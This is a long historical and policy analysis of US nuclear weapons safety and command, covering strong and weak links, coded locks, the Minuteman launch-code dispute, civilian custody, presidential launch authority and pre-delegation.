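By the late 1960s, different agencies were calculating the risk in different ways. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others also counted how unlikely the accident was. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, settled the matter with criteria that the United States still essentially uses:

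- In normal storage and operation, the probability that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the "pre-arm" signal, which a crew sends when it intends to use the weapon. They therefore do not constrain the weapon during actual use, the period that matters for the "always" demand. They also apply to each weapon separately. If 10,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that a fault would detonate at least one of them in normal conditions would be about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes.

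### Strong links and weak links

The criteria were hard to meet. The ready/safe switches on many bombs ran on small motors powered by a 28-volt current from the aircraft, and a loose wire in a crash could supply the same current. A switch of this type had been the last barrier to detonation at Goldsboro. When Sandia's engineers exposed components to fires and impacts, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. They filled a "burned board room" with the results and showed it to managers and Pentagon visitors.

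Sandia's solution starts with a metal barrier that encloses the parts that can cause a detonation and keeps out stray electricity. A real arming signal must still get in, so the barrier has one entrance, controlled by a tough mechanical switch called a strong link. The strong link opens the path only when it receives a particular complex pattern, the "unique signal". Engineers choose a pattern that a fire, lightning or damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store this signal and receives it only when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

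A hot enough fire could still melt the barrier, so an essential component inside it is designed to fail first. This component, called a weak link, may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier and strong link fail. The weapon can therefore no longer detonate by the time stray current could get in.

Engineers cannot practically test a single device often enough to show that it fails only once in a million accidents. Instead they combine independent systems, such as two that each fail once in 1,000 accidents. Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

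Strong and weak links barely reduce readiness because they respond to physical signs that separate deliberate use from an accident. A weak link disables a weapon only when the weapon is already in serious danger, for example in a burning aircraft. Blair describes a much cruder safeguard. When a launch centre's instruments suggested that a Minuteman missile might be about to launch itself, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid. They hoped the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. The truck would block a properly ordered launch just as well as an accidental one.

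A strong link is still one more part that could fail, and a fault that corrupted the unique signal would lock a weapon that the crew was authorized to use. Evidence that this rarely happens is indirect. Miller and colleagues described the reliability of American weapons in 1987 as very high, when much of the stockpile already had the new devices.

Adding the safeguards mainly took money and time. Almost every weapon of the 1970s needed alterations, and both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for them. By 1990, more than two decades after Sandia began recommending these designs, only half the stockpile had them. The Pentagon officially ranked nuclear safety first among its requirements for new warheads and operational reliability fourth. But in a review of a book on nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) agreed with Schlosser that in practice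 the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concerns about safety. Officials may reject a safeguard that hardly affects readiness because they believe it will reduce readiness, or because they would rather spend the money on something else.

### Coded locks on the weapons

Permissive action links guard against a person who can send the right signal, which strong and weak links do not. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which Agnew had found guarded by little more than a sentry's rifle. Nuclear Secrecy Blog says that the administration wanted to prevent anyone from using the weapons without a coded authorisation, and connects this with the Cuban missile crisis and the danger that a low-level misunderstanding might escalate. The crisis came four months after the order, so it can only have strengthened an existing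 concern.

Some early locks took a four-digit code, entered with a portable device. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a patient thief could eventually find the right one. Later locks used six or twelve digits and allowed only a few attempts. The limit makes guessing almost hopeless, but it creates a small risk on the "always" side, because a loyal crew could enter the code wrongly under stress and lock itself out of its own weapon. Modern American locks are believed to need a factory rebuild after such a lockout.

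Military commanders resisted the locks because they worried that a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis, and because they didn't want to lose their independence. But the locks helped readiness in one respect, by letting the United States spread its weapons across more sites in Europe without giving up control over them. This made a Soviet attack less likely to destroy or capture them all at once.

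### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

The best-known story about military resistance concerns the US-based Minuteman missiles, which Kennedy's order did not cover. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts a conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minutemen had special locks, which he considered essential for preventing unauthorised launches. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

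Blair's account draws on his service as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*). According to Blair, the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero, and the zeros remained until 1977. He believed that Strategic Air Command worried much less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with wartime orders.

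After the story spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Pentagon's reply that the military had never used eight zeros to enable, or unlock, a Minuteman missile. Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, quotes more of the reply, which said that a crew must first enable the missile and two separate launch centres must then command the launch, using codes that the centres do not store.

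Blair answered in 2015 by quoting the Air Force's own documents. The Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 said that under normal conditions the eight dials on the enabling panel "will be set at 00000000". The launch checklist had a step for turning a switch on that panel but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual described a different panel and added a step telling crews to insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

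His best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, now declassified. According to the history, the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead. Commanders wrote this for their own records long before the dispute began, and it contradicts any suggestion that the codes had always come from outside.

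The denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, since the zeros may have been the resting position of the dials while the panel itself supplied the code that unlocked the missile. The manual's description of the switch fits this reading. The reply to Congress also described procedures that did apply after 1977. But neither point weakens Blair's central claim that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. Blair campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and this report relies mainly on his quotations from the documents, but he gives page references that others can check.

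A single person could not have launched a missile by dialling zeros. A launch also required two keys, locked safes and verified launch codes, according to HuffPost, which cites the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. But in practice, the main barriers to unauthorised use were the crews' discipline and the need for several people to cooperate. Blair considered the 1977 panel the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch.

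The reason for the change was partly financial. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crew members, who would then have to serve more often. To make the more frequent shifts bearable, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. Blair says officers had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. The lock compensated for having only one officer awake. It also created the dependence Strategic Air Command had feared, because turning the keys now had no effect unless the crew had received the code.

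### Whether engineering can remove the dilemma

If strong links can make warheads safer with little loss of readiness, similar designs might do the same for the whole command system. Weaver suggests that engineers could redesign parts of it to fail safe without making it harder to send and verify genuine orders. He also reports that experts at a 2012 workshop worried more about cost, command and control, and security than about the safety of existing American warheads, which did not greatly concern them.

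The objection is largely right for accidents. Deliberate use begins with a signal that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce, so designers can build a switch that responds only to that signal. There is no such physical difference between an unauthorised order and a genuine one. A lock can check whether a code is correct, but a correct code works equally well for a president, a rebellious general or a thief who has stolen it. With a lock, preventing unauthorised use therefore depends on the people who hold and transmit the code.

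As with the bomb in the frontier bunker, either the crew or a distant headquarters must hold the code, and each choice weakens one of the two demands. The people who handle codes also need supervision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three members of a missile crew at Minot fell asleep while in possession of classified launch code devices.

Some of the coded locks on nuclear warheads, called permissive action links, are open long before a war. War on the Rocks says that the links mainly protect warheads in transit and storage, and that personnel unlock warheads for silo and submarine missiles before fitting them. After that, control depends on other codes and on the crews. A Nautilus Institute essay on regional nuclear powers argues that these locks can only delay unauthorised use, and that leaders may be unable to transmit codes at the height of a war. Every state with such controls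 therefore has to decide when to lift them.

A state could make the code-holders redundant too. Suppose it gives the codes to three headquarters, any two together can release them, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down. The system would then fail about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a surprise attack had a 10 per cent chance of destroying all three headquarters, the system would fail in just over 10 per cent of such attacks. A broken timer in one bomb does not break the timer in another, but an enemy can make all the headquarters fail together by striking them at once.

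Locking weapons with codes can make them easier to secure, even though the codes must then be guarded. A few headquarters are easier to guard than thousands of weapons at scattered bases, and a lock that delays a thief gives soldiers time to recover the bomb. In peacetime, when the leadership can easily send the codes, the locks barely reduce readiness. They reduce it more after a surprise attack, when the leadership may be unable to send the codes, unless commanders already hold them.

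## Civilian control as a third demand

A coded lock keeps a weapon inert until someone sends the code, and political leaders care who can send it. Feaver and Geers therefore describe a trilemma. They write that leaders wanted the highest level of civilian control over nuclear weapons in addition to "always" and "never", and that this was far more control than they required over conventional weapons.

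Civilian control means that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint decide whether to use the weapons, and officers cannot take the decision from them. A general who fires without an order violates both this demand and "never". But if a law gave the decision to a committee of generals, a strike the committee ordered would have proper authority and so would not violate "never", even though civilians would have lost control.

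President Truman said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". He said the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Senator Ben Cardin quoted the remark at a 2017 hearing on presidential launch authority, and the transcript appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

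### Serving two demands at the expense of the third

If civilians keep the nuclear cores in their own vaults, soldiers can neither set off a nuclear explosion by accident nor use a bomb without permission. This supports "never" and civilian control, but it reduces readiness, because someone has to deliver the cores before the forces can use the bombs.

A government could instead let any two of three military headquarters release the weapons, which helps with both "always" and "never". But civilians would lose control, because two generals could start a nuclear war without their approval.

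A government could serve both "always" and civilian control by giving launch codes to the president and every civilian in the line of succession, and letting each of them order a strike alone. An attack on the capital would then be less likely to leave the forces without a civilian commander. But a thief would have many more codes to steal, and two officials might each believe they were in charge. Feaver and Geers raise the second problem, which they call "multiple presidents", about schemes that pass command down a list as officials drop out of contact. In their view, Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders favoured "always" at the expense of "never" and civilian control.

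Tight control from the top can also defeat itself. Feaver's written statement for the hearing, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), describes a "paradox of control". The more superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about or understand. If Blair's account is right, the Minuteman locks that McNamara trusted are an example.

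### The custody dispute

On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an American general signed a receipt for the test's plutonium. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats this as the first transfer of nuclear components from scientists to the Army. It took the Pentagon another 14 years to gain full custody of the weapons at the armed forces' own storage sites.

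The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilian commissioners. The president could still transfer weapons to the armed forces. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the new atomic agency's board and run the agency day to day.

The military wanted possession for three reasons, which General Kenneth Nichols set out at a meeting in May 1948 and in a memorandum afterwards. The weapons had to be available at once in an emergency. The men who would use them needed experience handling, assembling and repairing them, or nobody could rely on the weapons in battle. And the chain of command had to run unbroken from the president to the fighting units. Nichols wrote that a function "controlled by two masters" could fail through confusion about who had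 to do what. An acting secretary of defense made a similar case in the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, objecting that the AEC and the Pentagon shared responsibility for storage, maintenance and security.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after, and that skilled civilians who inspected them could also spot possible improvements. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, refused to give up custody, although he conceded that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

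The Soviet blockade of Berlin, which began on 24 June 1948, exposed a drawback of civilian custody. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States with the AEC. On 21 July, James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked for the bombs to be transferred to the military. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called the custody of atomic weapons a "proper function of the civil authorities". The AEC and the military then planned how to hand the weapons over quickly in an emergency.

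By 1950 the AEC's custody was already partly nominal. At a storage site code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under the AEC's supervision. The AEC did not have enough staff to do the work without them.

The Korean War began to weaken civilian custody. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the armed forces take the non-nuclear parts of some bombs to Britain, and later to Guam and aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the nuclear capsules at home. On 6 April 1951 he told Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, that he would also transfer a few complete weapons. According to the Department of Energy, Truman explained that Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea. He had made the decision before inviting Dean to discuss it. He named the Air Force's chief of staff as his personal representative for custody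 of the weapons, so the officer formally held them for the president.

*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) forwarded a summary of the AEC's account of the later transfers to President Kennedy's national security adviser. In June 1953 Eisenhower let the armed forces have a nuclear capsule for each set of non-nuclear parts they already held. The AEC objected to handing over thermonuclear weapons, and in 1955 Eisenhower left some of the weapons at dispersed sites in its custody. But from June 1956 the AEC exercised that custody through military officers it designated as its "custodians". A presidential directive of April 1956 also provided for the automatic transfer of the entire stockpile in an emergency. Plans for 1960 and 1961 left less than 10 per cent of the stockpile with the AEC, and the Pentagon's history dates "final custody" to 1966–67.

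The Pentagon had an interest in how people remembered the dispute, but the summary of the AEC's paper gives much the same sequence of events and differs mainly in tone. It describes the spring of 1956 as the end of any concerted AEC effort to invoke the principle of civilian control.

As late as January 1969, National Guard units ran more than half of the air defence sites in the continental United States, some of them with nuclear-armed missiles. The guardsmen did not work for the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the warheads. At each site, a separate federal detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

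Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* treats the dispute as a contest between assertive control, in which civilian leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, and delegative control, in which lower-level commanders have it. The United States moved towards delegative control in the 1950s, and the coded locks of the 1960s partly reversed that shift. Feaver also argues that new weapons blur the line between civilian and military expertise, and that civilian leaders decide where to redraw it. Feaver and Geers conclude that the American system grew out of a series of compromises among the three demands.

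The dispute was at first about who held the bombs. Once weapons were sealed with the core inside, civilians could no longer keep the core in a vault, and a lock became the more practical way to let soldiers hold a weapon without being able to use it.

### Competing explanations

Feaver attributes disputes like this to the two sides' different preferences. Officers expect to fight the war, so they want weapons they can use quickly, while civilians worry more about accidents, unauthorised use and losing control of a conflict. Feaver and Geers add that officers may want to fire early to save their forces, whereas civilians may accept some losses to stop a war from spreading. This account predicts that the armed forces will press for possession of the weapons and resist locks on them, and they did both. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had built up Strategic Air Command, told a presidential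 commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

The account fits less well when civilians sided with the military. Forrestal was a civilian, as was Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who headed the committee linking the AEC and the military. Carpenter asked Nichols to draft his memorandum as a joint recommendation for transfer. In 1950 the AEC's own staff recommended giving up the non-nuclear parts. The offices these people held predict their positions better than whether they were civilians or military officers. The Korean War also explains the timing of the first transfers better than any change in what either side preferred.

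Scott Sagan's organisation theory starts from routines instead of preferences. It predicts that a large organisation will cut corners, protect its reputation and learn slowly, and that added safeguards can cause new failures. This implies that moving weapons from soldiers to civilians would do little for safety by itself. The skipped checks at Minot and the forgotten recommendations at F.E. Warren fit the theory, and so does the slow spread of modern safety devices, for which civilian officials and laboratories shared the blame. Quick corrections, such as NORAD's change to its test messages after June 1980, fit it less well. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion also fits less well, but it is only weak evidence against the theory, which does not predict how often failures should occur. The theory also does not explain why custody changed hands when it did.

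Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair focused on how the command system would behave in a crisis. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Bracken compared nuclear forces on alert with the mobilising armies of 1914. As an alert rises, commanders lift restraints, and each side's warning system reacts to the other's preparations. The president's command post then works more like a safety catch on other triggers than like a trigger itself. If Bracken is right, civilian control is weakest in a severe crisis, when it matters most. In June 1980, an airborne command post took off needlessly because an alert continued under its own momentum. But that alert ended without a spiral of escalation, and so did the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces were on a much higher alert for weeks.

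Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) identified the command system as the most vulnerable part of the deterrent. His argument predicts pressure to launch on warning and to let forces act even if the leadership can't reach them. The few minutes a president has to decide and the eight zeros on the Minuteman panels both fit this prediction. But the new Minuteman locks introduced in 1977 don't fit it, because they made crews more dependent on the communications he considered fragile. Staffing costs explain that change better than fear of a surprise attack.

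The preferences Feaver describes best explain the custody dispute, provided that the office a person holds matters more than whether they serve in the military. Sagan explains more of the accidents, and Bracken and Blair explain more of the alerts. All of these accounts place the main danger at levels below the president, or in the links between the president and the forces.

### Harold Hering's question

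In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training in California to join a Minuteman launch crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training. Hering asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

The Air Force told a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether it is lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had put conditions on his willingness to launch. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience.

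The codes in a launch order establish who gave it, but nothing in the procedure tests that person's state of mind. If a deranged president ordered a strike and the crews obeyed, all three demands would be met: the weapons would work when ordered, nobody would use them without authority, and an elected civilian would be in control. The strike would not necessarily be an authorised mistake either, because a president in a rage may have all the facts right.

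The Air Force still had a reasonable argument against letting launch crews judge. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command who had spent much of his early career in launch centres, told the senators in 2017 that as a launch officer he had no way to know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, said the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision, which belonged to the defense secretary and the most senior generals. This leaves Hering's question to people better placed to answer it, without settling what they should do.

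### The Senate hearing of 2017

The hearing on 14 November 2017 was the first that either chamber's foreign affairs committee had held on the subject since 1976. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Senator Chris Murphy said that he and others feared an unstable president might order a nuclear strike wildly out of step with the national interest.

Kehler testified that the military must refuse an illegal order, and that as commander he had considered it his job to judge whether an order was legal. An order had to meet a military need, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid harm out of proportion to its purpose. If he'd had doubts, he would have told the president he was not ready to proceed. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then. "I do not know exactly," Kehler replied. McKeon thought the president could tell the defense secretary to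 give the order again, and could replace either the secretary or the commander if they resisted, a situation he called a constitutional crisis.

A test of legality would catch only some bad orders. Kehler explained that lawyers review the prepared strike options before they enter the president's book, so an impulsive president who chose one would be choosing a plan lawyers had already approved. The circumstances might still make the strike unlawful, but Senator Todd Young could find no clear standard for deciding this. Feaver said that officers presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that no formal mechanism allows a senior officer to veto such an order.

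Feaver thought that the check on a president's launch order depends on whether the military or the president starts the process. If the military wakes the president with news of an attack, the president has minutes to decide, and the forces will carry out the decision. If an angry president wakes the military and demands a strike, he needs the cooperation of many people, who will ask why. This is plausible, but it assumes that the president goes through those people, and the Pentagon's command centre can send out a launch order quickly enough to leave little time for questions.

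CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* raises the opposite worry, that generals have too much influence. Although the president's sole authority formally assures civilian control, a president who must decide alone depends heavily on whoever supplies the information and the criteria for the decision, and in a nuclear crisis that is largely the military.

### Whether a second person should have to agree

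At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall pointed out that the president is the only exception to the two-person rule. He asked whether someone else, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike. None of the witnesses supported the idea. McKeon thought it unwise to dilute the president's authority because of distrust of one president. Feaver warned that such a law would raise constitutional questions and might weaken deterrence. Kehler distinguished the commander-in-chief's constitutional powers from the procedures that prevent unauthorised use, which include the two-person rule.

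The case for requiring a second person's consent is that it would extend the two-person rule, which already works against lone offenders, to the president, the one person it leaves out. As with the key-holders, two people who judged independently would be far less likely than one to order a strike wrongly. The requirement would weaken "always" slightly if it applied only to first use, when no missiles are on their way. Strictly speaking, though, it would change what counts as a proper order rather than help the military meet the existing "never" demand. A strike ordered by the president alone would be unauthorised, and crews who refused to carry it out would be enforcing negative control.

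The argument against requiring a second person's agreement is that voters chose the president to make this decision. Senator Marco Rubio made this argument at the hearing and warned against letting "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command disobey orders they disliked. He also feared that allies who doubted American promises might build their own weapons, and that North Korea might think American politics would hold the president back. If the second person were a general, an officer could veto an elected leader's decision, which is the opposite of civilian control.

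Whether requiring a second person's consent is compatible with civilian control depends on who that person is. Requiring a general's consent would breach civilian control. A defense secretary is a civilian, but the president can dismiss one who refuses, so the secretary's judgement is not independent. The vice president is the strongest candidate because he is an elected civilian whom the president cannot dismiss. Requiring his consent would still divide a power that the Constitution gives to the president as commander-in-chief. For a first strike with time to deliberate, it would reduce the danger that Hering described and keep the decision with elected civilians.

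Feaver was wary of legislation because earlier changes to the command system had produced unexpected results. But he thought it worth examining proposals that left responses to an attack unchanged and required extra checks on the order when there was plenty of time.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, is based on Congress's sole power to declare war. Its main clauses, quoted by Sirota in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Markey, the bill's coauthors urged President Biden to end sole authority over first use before he left office. They said the bill was not a partisan effort and that they had first introduced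 it under Obama. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an early 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, reported 26 cosponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, but no hearings.

The bill's definition of first use matters more than its supporters suggest. The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. Read literally, this would rule out launching on warning without congressional authorization, because the enemy's warheads would not yet have landed. It would therefore have blocked a launch based on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it would somewhat weaken the "always" requirement. It would also give the chairman, a serving officer, power over retaliation, because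 without his confirmation a response to a real attack would count as first use.

In its backgrounder on a different bill, *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*, the Office of Rep. Scott Peters objects that a president can order a strike without the agreement of Congress or senior military leaders. It argues that the Constitution leaves room for Congress to intervene because it does not define the commander-in-chief's powers. According to IBTimes UK, the bill would require additional certification before a nuclear strike in certain situations. Feaver had told the senators in 2017 that proposals for certification by other cabinet officials raised questions about usurping the president's authority.

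War with Iran made the debate more urgent. In 2017 McKeon had said that the president could not start a war with Iran, or with three other countries he named, without Congress. KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports that on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began strikes aimed at overthrowing Iran's government, without authorisation from Congress. In May, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) called on lawmakers and senior officials to guard against nuclear use in the war. Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026), an article in a partisan magazine, reports that by November more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

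Congress did not restrain the president even over the conventional war. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (2026) notes that the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging his war powers in Iran, and that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to follow its statutes and must rely on spending control, oversight and impeachment. These take weeks or months, too long to stop a nuclear strike that takes minutes. Sirota answers that the first-use bill would also give military leaders grounds to reject an order that came without proof of congressional authorisation. The officers who received the order would then be the immediate check on the president.

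## Passing down the ability to fire, and making the threat believable

The proposals in Congress assume that a president can reach the forces. A state must also decide what its forces should do if an attack kills the president or cuts communication with them. Before any attack, it can either give commanders the means to fire or accept that its weapons may be useless afterwards.

### What happens when contact fails

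Assertive command systems keep the ability to fire at the centre, while delegative ones pass it down. Arceneaux (2019) credits this standard distinction to Feaver and Scott Sagan in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on command systems in regional nuclear powers.

Assertive and delegative systems differ most once contact fails. If an enemy missile destroys the capital's transmitter, missile brigades in an assertive system cannot fire. This fail-safe design prevents unauthorised use but may let the attacker escape retaliation.

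A delegative system is fail-deadly because the brigades can still fire after the capital is destroyed. Destroying the capital therefore does not protect the attacker. But each brigade commander must judge whether silence from the capital means that the leaders are dead or only that the transmitter has failed. If he wrongly concludes that they are dead, he may start a nuclear war they did not want.

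### Every state hands over the ability to fire

In an essay for the Nautilus Institute, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that the choice between two types is misleading, and admits that he had relied on it himself. Presidents do not fly bombers or turn launch keys, so any state that wants to use a nuclear weapon must at some point give a working one to the people who will fire it. Every state therefore passes down the ability to fire eventually, whoever keeps the authority, and the useful question is when it does so.

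| When commanders get the ability | Narang's example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | Britain's missile submarines | Complacency, and a small risk that adds up over the years |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan | Units with little practice get working weapons under great stress |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa in the 1980s, which planned to reveal or test a bomb to obtain American help | The help comes too late |
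| Late in a war, perhaps after a nuclear attack | China | The command system breaks down before the forces can fire |

A state may hand over the ability to fire in peacetime because it trusts its crews and safeguards, as the United States did with much of its Cold War force. It may also do so because it fears its command system will collapse as soon as fighting starts, though Narang thinks probably no state is in that position today. Waiting until late in a war to hand over the ability is expensive, because the command links have to survive a nuclear attack. States that cannot afford such links tend to keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it abruptly when a crisis begins.

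A country can also pass down the ability to fire at different times for different weapons. From 1977, American Minuteman crews needed a code from outside the launch centre to fire, but the crews of Cold War missile submarines could do so without any contact with Washington.

Delegating for a shorter time does not necessarily reduce the risk. Suppose that weapons in commanders' hands have a one-in-10-million chance of unauthorised use on each day of peace and a one-in-1,000 chance on each day of a severe crisis. The total risk would be about one in 900 over thirty years of peacetime delegation and about one in 100 over ten days of delegation in a crisis. A state that delegates in peacetime also faces the crisis risk, but its crews will have handled the weapons for years, which may make them less likely to make mistakes.

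Arceneaux sorts command systems into three types by when leaders hand over the ability to fire: in peacetime (delegative control), early in a crisis (conditional control), or late in a crisis (assertive control). "Assertive" therefore no longer means that leaders never hand it over. Each type also has typical arrangements that an analyst can look for. Under assertive control, for example, a state often stores warheads apart from their missiles and fits them with coded locks, while under conditional control it keeps warheads and missiles close together, and any locks are easy to bypass.

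In his dissertation, Arceneaux explains the choice by three factors: whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how severe the domestic threats to the regime are, and how much independence the military has. He objects that earlier theories drew mostly on American experience and did not predict what a state would do when these pressures conflicted. For instance, a government threatened by a stronger neighbour has reason to delegate early, but if its own generals also threaten it, it has reason not to delegate at all.

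The evidence for all these classifications is thin. Narang concedes that scholars usually infer a state's command system from its general nuclear strategy, because states guard the details closely and seldom leave their peacetime routines. Arceneaux interviewed political and military figures from India, Pakistan and South Africa, but officials have good reason to tell a researcher that their weapons are under firm control. Nobody has seen how most of these systems would behave in a nuclear war.

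### Eisenhower's instructions

Pre-delegation gives people who are able to fire nuclear weapons the authority to do so in advance. President Eisenhower authorised it on 22 May 1957. According to Feaver and Geers, the resulting top-secret instructions let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself, and later asked his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to brief the commanders so that they all understood both the letter and the spirit of them.

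Officers had been asking for this kind of authority for years. In 1950 General LeMay argued that senior commanders had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had obtained this authority in practice. His successor at Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, NATO's supreme commander in Europe had prior authority to use them if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

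They consider the case for pre-delegation strongest for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-armed missiles meant to destroy incoming bombers. Crews would have had little time to fire, and an unauthorised shot would have exploded mainly over the United States or Canada, which was less likely to provoke Soviet escalation than an explosion on Soviet territory. But Canadians would have faced explosions overhead that their own government might not have approved. Eisenhower took a personal interest in this problem and accepted pre-delegation reluctantly. At a June 1958 meeting about air defence weapons, he stressed the weakness of coalitions and cited the military theorist Clausewitz's view that war is a political act, so civil authorities will seek to control it.

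### The 1968 revision of Furtherance

A plan called Furtherance extended well beyond air defence. Declassified papers quoted by Feaver and Geers show that it provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or nobody could find him. In a memorandum of 14 October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders direct the response at the Soviet Union or China alone, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. They also recommended dividing the instructions into two documents.

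The first two changes show how badly orders written in advance can fit the event. Under the earlier version, commanders who followed their instructions exactly could apparently have destroyed China in response to a Soviet attack, or turned a conventional war into a nuclear one. Neither action would have broken the "never" demand, because the president had approved the response beforehand.

It is unclear whether or when pre-delegation ended. Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the United States planned to revoke some or all of the 1950s provisions. Yet Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, which would extend the practice into the 1980s. Declassified documents show that American planners were still debating pre-delegation in that decade as one answer to decapitation. When Feaver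 and Geers wrote in 2017, the public did not know whether any such authority remained. Presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons.

### The case for pre-delegation

A state that can retaliate only on its president's order gives its enemy a reason to kill the president. If commanders can already fire without that order, killing the president or jamming communications no longer prevents retaliation.

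Feaver and Geers also prefer pre-delegation to the alternatives. By law, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the leaders of both houses of Congress, then to cabinet members. A nuclear attack could kill many of them at once, and few of the survivors would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Military command could instead pass from the president to the defense secretary and then down through senior officers. But this would give officers far more power than civilian leaders are likely to accept, and the Supreme Court might find it unconstitutional.

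Pre-delegation gives away less control. The president decides in advance who may act, in what circumstances and with which weapons, and his instructions replace the order he would have given. Elected civilians keep legal authority, and the president can take back control once communications return. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing, while a communications network built to survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive and might be impossible to build.

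### The case against it

A commander who must act when nobody in Washington answers needs everything required to give a valid launch order. A coded lock that only the president could open would prevent that commander from launching. But a commander with all the codes could also send the order in peacetime, and the crews who received it could not tell it from an authorized one. The two-person rule in the launch centre would not prevent this, because both officers would believe they were obeying a lawful order.

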